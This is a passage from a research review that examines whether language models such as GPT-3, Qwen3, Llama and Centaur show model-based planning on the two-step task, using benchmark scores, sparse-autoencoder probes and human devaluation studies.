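This calculation is pessimistic because every run contains both common and rare transitions. If GPT-3 was more repetitive in some runs than in others, most of that difference would cancel out in the comparison, but differences between runs in how it responded to rare transitions would remain. Binz and Schulz could have accounted for these remaining differences by calculating the effect separately in each run and then testing the 200 results.

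### CogBench and its score

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested 35 models, running 100 simulations of 20 days for each by default. *CogBattery* (2026), a later benchmark, reports that CogBench's published version had 40 models. Coda-Forno and colleagues measured model-basedness as the interaction coefficient from a regression on stay probabilities, rescaled so that a random agent scores 0 and the average person scores 1.

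With reward and transition each coded as 0 or 1, an ordinary linear regression gives this score before rescaling:

(stay after common treasure − stay after common junk) − (stay after rare treasure − stay after rare junk)

The next table applies the formula to four agents. The first two come from the earlier worked example, and the mixture gives a rough idea of how an average person would score. The "last-treasure" agent always boards the ship named after the planet where it last found treasure. The "stay or leave" agent picks the planet it has just visited if it found treasure there and the other planet if it found junk.

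| Agent | Common, treasure | Common, junk | Rare, treasure | Rare, junk | Score | Rough human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture (w = 0.4) | 86% | 49% | 81% | 59% | 0.15 | 1 |
| Model-based | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 0.40 | 2.7 |
| Last-treasure | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 6.7 |
| Stay or leave | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 13.3 |

Both simple rules outscore the planner because they never choose at random and the planner often does. A language model at zero temperature has the same advantage over people. A score of 3 therefore does not mean a model plans three times as much as a person.

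Among the well-known models, GPT-4 scored far above people. The other proprietary models that could solve the task scored at least as high as people. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that good performance can serve as a sign of model-basedness. However, they note that model-free and model-based agents earn the same on average in this version of the task, so planning cannot explain why some models earned more. Those models may have chosen better aliens or followed the task better.

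Larger models had higher scores (β = 0.481, p < 0.001). The amount of training data and the inclusion of computer code made no clear difference. The effect of size is less certain than the p value suggests, because some companies do not publish the size of their models, so the researchers used the best figures they could find. Also, 24 of the 35 models were versions of LLaMA-2, although the regression accounted for models being related.

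Training from human feedback uses people's ratings of a model's answers to guide its further training. It reduced models' average distance from people across the benchmark's ten behavioural measures by 11.7%. This average doesn't show whether feedback raised or lowered the two-step score. GPT-4 scored far above people on the two-step measure, so becoming more human-like on it would mean a lower score.

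Coda-Forno and colleagues also tried two prompting techniques on GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and LLaMA-2. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to break the problem into steps before answering, raised the score by 65% on average. "Take-a-step-back" prompting, which asks the model to identify the relevant concepts and principles before reasoning from them, raised it by 119%. On a test of probabilistic reasoning, chain-of-thought prompting helped more.

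### Models that reason before answering

All of these models are now several generations old. Since then, developers have trained models to write out long reasoning before they answer, without a special prompt. Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026), in *NeuReasoner*, ran CogBench on three sizes of Qwen3, a family of models from 2025 in which users can turn this reasoning on or off. They also tested a method of their own, which leaves the reasoning off but calls the model 11 to 39 times for each decision, with prompts that direct it to different parts of the problem. The two-step scores, where 1 is the human average, were:

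| | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0.84 | 2.20 | 3.05 |
| Reasons first | 5.38 | 6.13 | 6.77 |
| NeuReasoner prompts | 4.41 | 5.53 | 3.56 |

Reasoning raised the score by about 4 at every model size. Because the increase was consistent, reasoning probably strengthens the pattern, but the exact numbers are unreliable. Javadov and colleagues describe the two-step test as a single session of about 25 trials, although a note to their results refers to 25 episodes. They report an error of zero for the score because each condition produced only one coefficient, but a coefficient estimated from a small number of choices is still uncertain.

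If there were about 25 trials, only about seven would have had rare transitions, with three or four ending in treasure and the same number in junk. Changing one choice would then shift a stay probability by at least 25 percentage points. By the formula above, the score cannot exceed 2 before rescaling, so a rescaled score of 6.77 means that one unit on the human scale equals at most 0.30 on the original scale. A single choice could therefore move the rescaled score by nearly one unit, or more.

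A check that Javadov and colleagues ran on their method also suggests that the scores are very noisy. They sampled 20 answers for each decision from the 8B model without reasoning and used the majority answer. The score fell from 0.84 to −0.08. They argue that voting destroys the dependence between trials that planning needs. But every sample comes from a prompt with the same record of past trials, so the majority answer should usually match the single most likely answer, and the drop could easily be due to chance.

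In these results, Qwen3 32B without reasoning scored three times as high as people on model-basedness but earned no more reward than a random agent. This weakens Coda-Forno and colleagues' suggestion that performance indicates model-basedness.

There appear to be no published stay probabilities or model-basedness scores for GPT-5, GPT-6 or the recent Claude and Gemini models. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) report the closest result in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They gave five current language models information about the task's reward structure and compared their answers with human choices over 150 trials. The models matched the human choices about as well as a model fine-tuned on human data did. Because people's choices mix model-based and model-free patterns, this match does not show how strongly the models' own choices would follow the model-based pattern.

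Da Pelo and colleagues asked the models for each decision 150 times at zero temperature, and the answers varied, so a single run of the task at that setting may not be repeatable. Every human choice appeared at least once among the models' answers, presumably including choices that were hard to predict. Javadov and colleagues treated their zero-temperature answers as deterministic, but a second run might have given a different score.

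### Going back to the last treasure

When the ships have the same names as the planets, a model can follow the last-treasure rule without knowing the transitions. If the latest treasure was on planet X, the model only has to repeat the letter X. In the original task, a person who wanted to return to the same place would also have to remember which Tibetan character usually led there.

One of GPT-3's results is evidence against this rule. An agent that follows the rule should switch after a rare transition that leads to treasure, as GPT-3 tended to do. After junk, the place of the last treasure has not changed, so the agent should stay equally often after common and rare transitions, but GPT-3 stayed more often after rare ones. However, this is the result that a small correlation between trials could undermine. Even if it is real, it would not establish that GPT-3 was planning, because the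 stay-or-leave rule also produces it.

Newer models show a similar imbalance on a simpler task. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 on a choice between two options whose reward probabilities sometimes changed. All three models almost always repeated a choice that had just been rewarded, but they switched much less reliably after an unrewarded one. If models treated planets the same way, they would show a strong effect of transition type after treasure and a weak one after junk, as GPT-3 did. A planner that learns more from rewards than from their absence would also show this pattern, so the imbalance is consistent with both explanations.

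Changing the names would make a better test. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) includes a transcript of Kool and colleagues' version of the task, in which spaceships V, X, M and D fly to planets Z and P. A model has to connect the ship with the planet, either from the record or from a rule it has learned, because it cannot choose a ship by repeating the planet's letter. With two pairs of ships, researchers can also test whether a model carries over what it learns from one pair to the other, as Kool and colleagues did with people.

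Researchers could also give the ships misleading names. Suppose ship X usually flies to planet Y, and the record clearly shows this. After finding treasure on Y, a planner should board ship X, while a model that repeats the planet's letter would board ship Y.

### Familiar experiments and changes of wording

Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of the two-step task. Papers have explained since 2011 that a planner should tend to switch after a rewarded rare transition, so a model could have learned this answer along with the description of the experiment. Binz and Schulz had the same concern about 12 famous puzzles and scenarios that they gave to GPT-3. It answered all 12 correctly or with a typical human mistake, but it often made serious errors when the puzzles were changed slightly.

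This was why they turned to tasks like the two-step task, where a program generates new events in each run. Coda-Forno and colleagues defend their benchmark in a similar way. Generating new events rules out a memorised sequence of choices, but a model could still have memorised the general strategy, and the training data of models trained after 2022 may include Binz and Schulz's own discussion of it. The large effect of take-a-step-back prompting would fit this explanation, since asking for the relevant principles could lead a model to draw on descriptions of the experiment in its training data. The prompt could equally help a model that is solving the problem for the first time.

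If the model recalled the strategy, its choices would still be somewhat informative, because it would have to recognise which transitions were rare and apply the strategy to new events. But its score would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in an unfamiliar situation, where it has no published strategy to recall.

Binz and Schulz also acknowledge that GPT-3's behaviour on the two-step task might change with small changes to the prompt. One of their 12 puzzles asks which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. GPT-3 solved it when the cards were listed as A, K, 4 and 7, but failed when they were listed as 4, 7, A and K. All 200 runs of the two-step task used the same basic text, so the p values don't account for variation between prompts.

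GPT-3 also tended to repeat options that it had seen often, which Binz and Schulz partly attribute to its training to predict the next word. In the two-step task, this habit would make the model stay more often after common transitions. When the model boards ship Y and reaches planet Y, the new line in the record contains the letter Y twice, but when it reaches planet X, each letter appears once. Because this happens after both treasure and junk, the habit should not by itself raise the model-basedness score. A fixed preference for the first option in the question would not raise it either. To produce the signature, a model has to respond differently to letters that appear with treasure than to letters that appear with junk.

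People are sensitive to wording as well. Feher da Silva and Hare's improved instructions roughly doubled the weight participants gave to model-based values compared with the original experiment. So if a language model's score changes with the prompt, that doesn't prove the model doesn't plan, but researchers need to test several prompts before they attribute a score to the model. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* shows one way to do this, using versions of the transcript that remove the instructions, mask the content or leave only the history.

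### Short runs

Twenty days is a short time to learn about four aliens. A model that visited them equally often would see each one five times, so its estimate of an alien's chance of giving treasure would have a standard error of about 0.22. That is larger than the average gap of 0.17 between two options in the original task. Even a perfect planner would often favour the wrong alien, so GPT-3's 52% success rate is not surprising.

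One advantage of short runs is that a language model could hardly learn a reward-as-cue rule from 20 days of rewards. Akam and colleagues' reward-as-cue agent needed many trials to learn which action was best after each outcome. If a language model follows such a rule, the rule must have come from its earlier training or from the names of the ships. Neutral names would remove the second possibility.

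The CogBench score uses only the previous day. Longer runs would make it easier to apply Akam and colleagues' regression on several past trials, which could detect a model that follows the stay-or-leave rule. Da Pelo and colleagues' 150-trial experiment shows that much longer runs are now practical. The existing design already gives 1,900 choices per model when researchers run all 100 simulations, which is enough to look for a strong influence from earlier days.

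### Whether the written reasoning drives the choice

*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) cautions that the reasoning a model writes before answering can differ from the process that produces the answer. For example, a model could write that ship Y usually goes to planet Y, that planet Y has just given a reward, and that it should therefore take ship Y. But it might have chosen ship Y at the start and then written a justification.

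The reasoning text probably has some effect, since the same trained Qwen3 weights gave much higher scores with reasoning on. The results do not show which part of the text matters. Reasoning could help a model compare the ships' likely destinations, or it could just help the model keep track of which planet has been giving rewards. Better tracking would strengthen the model-based pattern even in a model that then followed a fixed rule.

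*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* provides some evidence that reasoning helps with this kind of tracking. In its task, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the biased one. Extended reasoning greatly improved models' use of the evidence they had collected, but only slightly improved their choice of buttons to press. Some reasoning models used the evidence better than people did. The task has no transitions to plan through, so this improvement came from inference alone.

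A method from *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) could help show how a model's written reasoning affects its choices in the two-step task. The method cuts the reasoning off at different points, gives the partial text back to the model, and measures how likely each answer has become. If the model already strongly favoured one ship before its reasoning reached the transitions, its later discussion of where the ships go probably did not cause the choice. Researchers could also edit the reasoning to swap the ships' usual destinations and check whether the choice reverses. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) takes another approach to this task and examines the model's internal activity directly.

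## Internal features of language models, and models fine-tuned on human choices

A language model that chooses like a planner on the two-step task might be planning, following a rule, or copying the way people choose. Some researchers have studied how Llama, a language model from Meta, learns from rewards in its prompt. They examined its internal activity during a simple two-step task and found a signal that resembles a reward prediction error. Others have trained Llama on millions of human choices, after which it produced the same range of two-step patterns as people. This shows that a model can acquire the model-based signature from training that never rewards it for finding treasure.

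### A two-step task without rare transitions

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In each episode, Llama picks Left or Right and is shown either an apple or an orange, then picks Left or Right again and receives points. The same two choices always lead to the same result. Llama did 100 runs of 30 episodes. The choices in the first seven episodes of each run were random, so that the record in its prompt covered a range of options. Llama often found the best pair of choices. An 8-billion-parameter version did no better than chance.

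Because this task has no rare transitions, it cannot produce the usual model-based signature. The researchers instead asked which of four simple learners best predicted Llama's choices:

- **Q-learning** stores a value for each action in each state. After the first choice, it moves that choice's value towards the value of the best option in the state it has reached.
- **A myopic learner** counts only immediate points. The first choice never earns any, so this learner has no preference between Left and Right at the first stage.
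- **A repetition model** favours whichever action Llama has picked most often in that state.
- **A look-up model** favours the actions from the highest-scoring episode so far.

Of the models compared, including the look-up model, Q-learning fitted Llama's choices best. Its negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the choices made, was 2,729, compared with 2,864 for the myopic learner (p = 0.001) and 5,745 for the repetition model. Llama's first choices therefore depended on points received only after the second choice.

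Both models still fit Llama's choices loosely. Llama made 4,600 choices after the random episodes. If the scores cover only these, Q-learning assigned an average probability of about 55% to the choice Llama made, and the myopic learner about 54%.

None of the four learners plans. A planner would also connect the first choice with later points, so Q-learning's advantage over the myopic learner is no evidence against planning. Fixed transitions make Q-learning and planning hard to tell apart, because the value of a first choice is the value of the state it always leads to. *Reinforcement Learning With Parsimonious Computation and a Forgetting Process*, which uses a similar task with human participants, notes that a learner in this situation does not need to treat the successive actions separately.

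### Looking for a prediction error inside Llama

Llama processes text through 80 layers, called blocks. After each block, it represents each piece of text as a list of 8,192 numbers. Each concept is spread over many of these numbers, which usually contribute to many unrelated concepts, so it is difficult to find a prediction error by looking at individual numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this list in a form that is easier to interpret. Its first layer turns the 8,192 numbers, h, into a set of features, z, which cannot be negative. Its second layer tries to rebuild the original list from those features. Training minimises

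(error in rebuilding h) + β × (penalty on the size of z)

The penalty pushes most features to zero, so the autoencoder has to rebuild each list from a few active ones. These active features often correspond to recognisable concepts or quantities. Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each block. On the two-step task, each had room for about 16,000 features, but at most a few dozen were ever active.

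They then compared the features with the temporal-difference error of the fitted Q-learner. This is the same step-by-step reward prediction error that Wang and colleagues calculated for their recurrent agents, but based on the Q-learner's action values instead of a network's own estimates. The closest match was a feature in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58. It also followed the error in two other versions of the task, where either the points or the transitions changed partway through. At that correlation, the error accounts for about a third of the variation in the feature, so the feature could also carry other information.

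To test whether this feature affected Llama's choices, the researchers set it to zero, rebuilt the activity in block 34 from the remaining features, and let Llama continue from there. Llama then earned fewer points, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Removing the feature with the weakest correlation in that block did not make its choices less like Q-learning. When the researchers instead multiplied the prediction-error feature by −10, features in later blocks tracked action values and prediction errors less closely.

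These interventions are much stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because they show that the feature contributes to the behaviour. The control is less convincing, because a feature unrelated to prediction errors may have little to do with the task, so removing it might be harmless anyway. A stricter control would remove features that matter for the task but do not track prediction errors.

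The researchers repeated most of the work with Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Neither model did the two-step task as well as Llama, and the fitted learners predicted their choices less accurately. But the two models' features correlated with prediction errors about as strongly as Llama's, so a model can contain such a signal without using it well.

### What a temporal-difference signal implies

Temporal-difference errors in Llama do not imply that it is model-free on this task, even though temporal-difference learning is the standard example of a model-free method. The error can be computed from values obtained by any method, so a planner can calculate its values from the transitions and still compare what it expected with what it got. Daw and colleagues found prediction errors of this kind in the human brain, and Wang and colleagues found them in their recurrent agents.

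The timing of the error could help distinguish a basic Q-learner from a planner. Suppose Left always leads to the apple, where the best option used to give 5 points and now gives 9. After one visit, both raise their estimate for that option to 7. The next time the Q-learner picks Left and sees the apple, it has an error of +2, because its stored value for Left is still 5. The planner has no error at the apple, because it has already worked out that Left is worth 7. Demircan and colleagues did not compare Llama's features with a planner's errors in this way. Their Q-learner also averaged its errors over the last four transitions, or two episodes, so it could pass part of the increase back to Left before choosing Left again, which would make it look more like a planner.

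An agent can also learn where its actions lead, using a temporal-difference error in its predictions of states instead of rewards. The successor representation stores, for each state or action, how often the agent can expect to visit every other state afterwards, with later visits counting for less. In the original two-step task, the entry for action A would be 0.7 for state X and 0.3 for state Y. If A then led to Y, a learner with a learning rate of 0.1 would change the entry to 0.63 and 0.37.

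An agent can multiply these numbers by the current values of X and Y to get the value of A. In a task with only one transition before the second choice, a model-based learner makes the same calculation, so the agent would show the full model-based signature. A temporal-difference signal is therefore compatible with either pattern of choices.

Another experiment suggests that Llama learns something like a successor representation. Llama read a sequence of 401 words generated by a random walk through a network of 15 words, divided into three tightly connected groups. There were no rewards, and Llama's only task was to predict the next word. Each word had four possible successors, so the best possible accuracy was 25%, and Llama reached 24.3%.

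Llama's features matched the successor representation (an average best correlation of 0.62) better than they matched a plain table of transition probabilities (0.49). They also matched the errors used to learn the successor representation (0.60) much better than a measure of how surprising each transition was (0.18). Removing the feature closest to the temporal-difference error lowered accuracy to 18.9%. Llama also represented which words linked one group to another, although predicting the next word did not require this.

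This result is relevant to planning because it concerns knowledge of what follows what. But Llama made no choices in the word task, and the two-step experiment did not test whether Llama used this kind of knowledge to choose. The test suggested earlier for other agents, in which they learn where their actions lead before they can earn any reward, would combine learning this knowledge with using it to choose.

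In a third task, Llama predicted the next moves of Q-learning agents searching a five-by-five grid for a goal, using a record of their earlier moves and rewards. Its predictions were better when the recorded rewards were the true ones than when they were random. Several of Llama's features correlated at 0.75 or more with the Q-learning agent's own prediction errors, and removing four of them made Llama's predictions much worse. A look-up model could explain Llama's predictions on this small grid, but not on a larger one with a new starting point in each episode.

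The grid result shows that a language model can track another agent's values and errors to predict what that agent will do. A prediction-error signal inside a language model may therefore be part of how it predicts someone else's learning. This possibility is especially relevant to models trained to predict people.

### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 psychology experiments with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. Each transcript describes a participant's whole session in words. The training left Llama's original weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total. It adjusted only the new weights, to make each human choice more probable given the text before it, and ignored errors in predicting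 the rest of the transcript.

The supplement to the *Centaur* preprint (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) lists two sets of two-step data, with 181 and 367 participants and 119,902 choices in total. The sample transcripts use Kool and colleagues' design, which has two pairs of spaceships and no rare transitions. They run for 200 and 125 days with one choice per day, but participants in the two sets averaged 292 and 183 choices. Each set contains two experiments, so the other experiment in each probably used the original design, with rare transitions and two choices per day.

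Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants in each experiment and tested how well Centaur predicted their choices. They also tested it on Feher da Silva and Hare's magic-carpet version, whose story was not in the training data. They compared Centaur with Llama without the extra training and with the hybrid of model-based and model-free learning. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per choice and, in brackets, the typical probability that each model assigned to the actual choice. Guessing would score 0.69 (50%).

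| | New participants, spaceship story | Magic-carpet story |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.50 (61%) | 0.51 (60%) |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.61 (54%) | 0.63 (53%) |
| Hybrid model | 0.60 (55%) | 0.61 (54%) |

Centaur clearly predicts these choices better than the hybrid model, and it does not depend on the wording of the spaceship story. However, the comparison puts the hybrid at a disadvantage because it used one set of parameters for everyone, whereas researchers usually fit the hybrid to each person separately. If half the participants were purely model-based and half purely model-free, a shared weight of 0.5 would describe none of them well. Centaur's input includes each participant's earlier choices, so it can adapt to the individual. The results do not show how much of its advantage comes from this adaptation.

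When Centaur predicts a person's choices, it always has that person's real history to work from. In a harder test, Binz and colleagues had Centaur do the task itself, adding its own choices to the transcript. Like people's behavior, the simulated runs looked purely model-free in some cases, purely model-based in others, and mixed in the rest. The distribution had two peaks, so Centaur was not simply imitating an average participant.

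Some runs in the peaks at either end may come from mixed strategies, because each run's position is estimated from a limited number of noisy choices. The same is true of the human participants, so noise could contribute to the resemblance. Binz and colleagues support the match with a plot of the two distributions. For an exploration task, they also tested statistically whether Centaur and people earned equivalent rewards.

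### How imitation produces the signature

Centaur's training loss is lowest when its predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies of human choices. If those choices contain the model-based signature, an accurate enough predictor will reproduce it.

Such a predictor can be as simple as a program that stores the four stay probabilities of the mixed learner from the earlier worked example and uses them to choose at random whether to repeat its last action. It would show the same reward effect and interaction as the original learner, without storing any values or information about where either action leads.

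The program would produce the same mixture in every run, so it could not explain the range of behavior across Centaur's runs. To produce that range, the predictor also needs to infer what type of person it is predicting and weight its predictions by the probability of each type, as Ortega and colleagues' ideal predictor does with hidden conditions.

Suppose there are only two types, with the stay probabilities from the same worked example. After a rewarded rare transition, the model-based type stays 60% of the time and the model-free type stays 90% of the time. A predictor that starts with equal odds will expect this person to stay 75% of the time. If the person switches, the probability that they are model-based becomes

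(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8

When the predictor generates its own run, it updates on its own choices in the same way. If it happens to switch after the first rewarded rare transition, it assigns a higher probability to the participant being model-based, and its chance of staying after the next such transition falls from 75% to 66%. Its next choices are then likely to raise that probability further. Over a long run, it tends to settle into one type, so the distribution across many runs has two peaks. Centaur may work differently, but the example shows that prediction alone can produce purely model-based runs.

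Centaur may still be able to plan. A network could predict the choices of a person who plans either by carrying out the same calculation as the person or by using a fixed rule that gives the same answers, and the simulated choices cannot show which it does.

Imitation matters more for the other half of goal-directed control, the outcome's value to the agent. Centaur returns to planets with treasure because the people in the transcripts did. If those people had been trying to avoid treasure, the same training would have produced a model that avoided it. The meta-trained recurrent agents differ because their training rewarded them for success on the task. Ordinary language models fall between the two, since they first learn to predict text written largely by people, and many are then trained further with rewards for good answers.

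### Does predicting people explain them?

Da Pelo and colleagues object to drawing conclusions about Centaur's cognition from its behaviour. In their reading, Binz and colleagues treat Centaur's success at reproducing human choices as a sign that its internal processes resemble human ones, and on that basis consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. Two systems can make the same choices through different processes, so the choices alone cannot support this inference. An experiment by Da Pelo and colleagues with prompted models also suggests that a good match to human choices is fairly easy to obtain.

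Binz and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their paper contains parts of one. They present Centaur as a first step and leave turning it into a theory to future research. They also tested it on new stories, altered tasks and a new domain. A model that had only memorised its training data should fail these tests, so Centaur's results make simple memorisation unlikely. They do not answer the main criticism, because a rule for choosing can carry over to a new story as easily as planning can.

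The preprint makes stronger claims in places. Binz and colleagues assess Centaur against 12 criteria for a theory of cognition from the psychologist Allen Newell, and mark nine as fulfilled, including rational, adaptive behaviour. They argue that Centaur meets this criterion because it learns from its prompt, and such learning implicitly carries out Bayesian inference, the standard for rational behaviour. This argument concerns what such systems can do in general. A separate test would be needed to show whether Centaur's two-step choices adapt to a goal.

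The best evidence that language models resemble people internally comes from brain scans. Binz and colleagues used scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices on the two-step task, and tried to predict activity across the brain from the internal activity of a language model reading the same trials. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did, and neither model had been trained on brain data.

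This shows that Centaur's activity contains information also present in people's brains during the task. Much of that information could be about the choice itself. The preprint reports that predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one participants used to press buttons. Binz and colleagues suggest that Centaur's accuracy at predicting choices may explain this. Centaur's activity also gave better predictions than Llama's in regions linked to reward and value, which is harder to attribute to hand movements. But a system that only predicted a person's values would also contain information about those values.

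### Using language models to improve theories of people

A language model can help researchers understand human choices even if it chooses differently than people do. Binz and colleagues show this with a method called scientific regret minimisation. Researchers find the human choices that a powerful model predicts correctly but a simple theory does not, look for what those choices have in common, and revise the theory. In a task about comparing products, this produced a short formula that fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

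Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, extend the method to the inside of the model. They group sparse autoencoder features that respond to similar material into "parcels", analogous to brain regions. In Gemma2-2B, the main model they studied, they used 270 parcels. They gave each parcel a description, such as detecting contradictions, and found that changing a parcel's activity tended to change the model's output in line with its description. Suppressing the parcels most closely linked to an ability also lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels.

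For the two-step task, Sun and colleagues start from the hybrid model and human choices. They identify responses that a language model can predict, examine which parcels are active when it simulates the behaviour, and use the apparent strategies to revise the hybrid model. The revised models of decision-making fit held-out human data better than the classical models.

That improvement suggests that people's choices contain regularities that the hybrid leaves out, which would be true even if the language model had supplied the idea by luck. The finding about the language model is narrower. Its activity while simulating human behaviour contains clues to the strategies people use. To learn whether those features guide the model's own decisions, researchers would need to change them while the model did the task for itself and see whether its response to rare transitions changed.

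Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, got a similar result without looking inside the language model. They had Qwen2.5-32B write and revise small programs that predict human choices, using Gillan and colleagues' data from 548 people. An automatic check rejected invalid programs, such as those that used outcomes the participant had not yet seen. The researchers fitted each program to the first half of a participant's trials and tested it on the second half. For people whose data was not used in the search, the best sets of programs averaged about 221 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 255 for a simplified hybrid model.

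Here the hybrid had separate parameters for each person and still predicted choices much less accurately than Qwen's programs. Centaur's advantage over the hybrid therefore probably reflects real gaps in the hybrid as well as the unequal comparison. Qwen's programs are only a few lines of arithmetic, so a model can predict people much better than the standard theory does without resembling them internally.

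## How two-step scores relate to outcome devaluation in people

Researchers who call a person or a network goal-directed because of a two-step score assume that the score predicts how that person or network would respond to outcome devaluation. Three studies gave the same people both tests, and in all three, those with higher model-based scores responded more to devaluation. The link looks modest in the largest study, though, and memory may explain part of it. No study appears to have given both tests to the same trained network or language model.

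### Three studies that used both tests

Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014), in *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, recruited 18 healthy men and asked them to arrive hungry. In the devaluation test, the men learned which abstract pictures led to chocolate milk or tomato juice. Each man then ate chocolate pudding or tomato soup until he found it unpleasant, and chose between the pictures again without receiving either drink. His score was higher the more he now avoided the picture for the matching drink compared with the picture for the other drink. The men also did the original two-step task for money.

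After exclusions, 13 men remained. Their devaluation scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the interaction in their stay probabilities, and of 0.50 with w, the fitted weight on model-based values. With so few people, the true value of the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The second correlation was significant only because the researchers used a one-tailed test.

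Gillan, Otto and colleagues built devaluation into the two-step task itself in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (2015), a year before their larger online study. Their 90 participants alternated between two games, one for gold coins and one for silver. Each coin was worth 25 cents and each choice cost 1 cent. After 200 trials, participants learned that the container for one colour was full, so they could not keep any more of those coins. They then had ten more chances to respond in each game, without seeing the results. Someone guided by the coins' current value should stop paying to play for the worthless ones.

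People who were more sensitive to devaluation had shown a stronger model-based signature earlier, in the two-step task (p = 0.003). The interaction coefficient, which measures that signature, was 0.08 for a person with average sensitivity to devaluation, 0.18 for someone one standard deviation above average, and about zero for someone one standard deviation below. Participants knew which coins had lost their value, because when given four seconds to collect any coins they liked, they took an average of 5.4 valuable ones and 0.6 worthless ones.

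In the first experiment, a coloured border showed which coin each game paid, so participants could avoid the worthless coin without knowing where any choice led. Gillan and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 95 new people and a single game, in which one second-stage state paid gold and the other silver. For 50 trials, one state paid 90% of the time and the other 10%, which led people to favour the first. They then made the first state's coin worthless. Participants now needed to know which choice usually led to which coin, and sensitivity to devaluation was again linked to the model-based signature (p < 0.001). Differences in how well people understood the instructions did not explain the link.

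*Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions* (Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues, 2016) used two separate tasks. The 28 participants learned which of two buttons to press for each of six animal pictures. A correct press opened a box containing another animal and some points. At the start of each later block, the researchers crossed out two of the animals inside the boxes. Participants then had one second to press for boxes whose contents still earned points, and had to avoid pressing for the others.

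Among the 25 people in the final analysis, sensitivity to devaluation had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the strength of model-based values in the two-step task. This strength is w multiplied by β, so it also rises when a person chooses less randomly. The correlation with w alone was 0.29 and not significant.

People with higher model-based scores pressed more often for outcomes that still had value (0.48), but they did not clearly press less often for devalued ones (−0.12). This is unexpected because holding back for devalued outcomes should distinguish goal-directed action from habit. The correlation may therefore partly reflect quick and attentive responding. *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, which compares two kinds of habit test, supports this concern. In its devaluation task, people withheld a substantial number of responses even when the outcome still had value.

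| Study | People analysed | How the outcome lost value | Correlation with model-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedel and colleagues | 13 | Eating until full | 0.71 |
| Gillan and colleagues, two games | 90 | Full coin container | About 0.30 |
| Gillan and colleagues, one game | 95 | Full coin container | About 0.37 |
| Sjoerds and colleagues | 25 | Crossed out on the screen | 0.43 |

The two figures marked "about" are correlations converted from the published regression results. They imply that the model-based score accounts for roughly 9% and 14% of the variation between people in sensitivity to devaluation. Statistically significant correlations from small studies tend to be too high. With 13 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.48 to be significant even in a one-tailed test. The larger samples are therefore a better guide, although noisy measurement could make their correlations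 too low. If random error made up 40% of the variation in each score, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.3.

No newer study seems to have given both tests to the same people, and no published study has failed to find the link. Later papers still rely on a few positive studies. A review of gambling research, *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?*, cites three as evidence for the link but questions whether the two-step task measures habit. *Reliance on model-based and model-free control in obesity* describes goal-directed and model-based control as related, "albeit weakly".

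None of the three studies found that model-free scores predicted insensitivity to devaluation. One explanation is that the devaluation tests involved too little practice to create strong habits. Another, which *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* favours, is that model-free learning depends on the value of past rewards, whereas a habit persists whatever its outcome is worth. Either way, an effect of reward in the two-step task is poor evidence of habit, and the lack of that effect in the 2018 recurrent networks is equally poor evidence that they would respond to devaluation.

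Foerde, Daw and colleagues gave the two-step task to 41 women with anorexia and 53 without (*Deficient Goal-Directed Control in a Population Characterized by Extreme Goal Pursuit*, 2021). The women with anorexia had lower model-based scores whether they played for money or for food they preferred. The researchers suggest that eating behaviour that looks strongly goal-directed may in fact be more habitual. But neither version of the task lowered the value of an outcome partway through, so this suggestion depends on two-step scores predicting how people would perform on a devaluation test.

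### What each test changes

The value of a first choice depends on where it leads, how likely a reward is there, and what that reward is worth. With p for the chance of reward in a state and u for its worth, the value of action A is

Value(A) = P(X|A) × p(X) × u(X) + P(Y|A) × p(Y) × u(Y)

The usual two-step task changes only p, the probability of an outcome. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, for instance, every reward was worth 1.0. Devaluation changes u, the outcome's value. Sjoerds and colleagues draw a similar distinction to explain why their two scores overlapped so little. They suggest that devaluation may capture sensitivity to an outcome's value, while the two-step task may capture sensitivity to how likely the outcome is.

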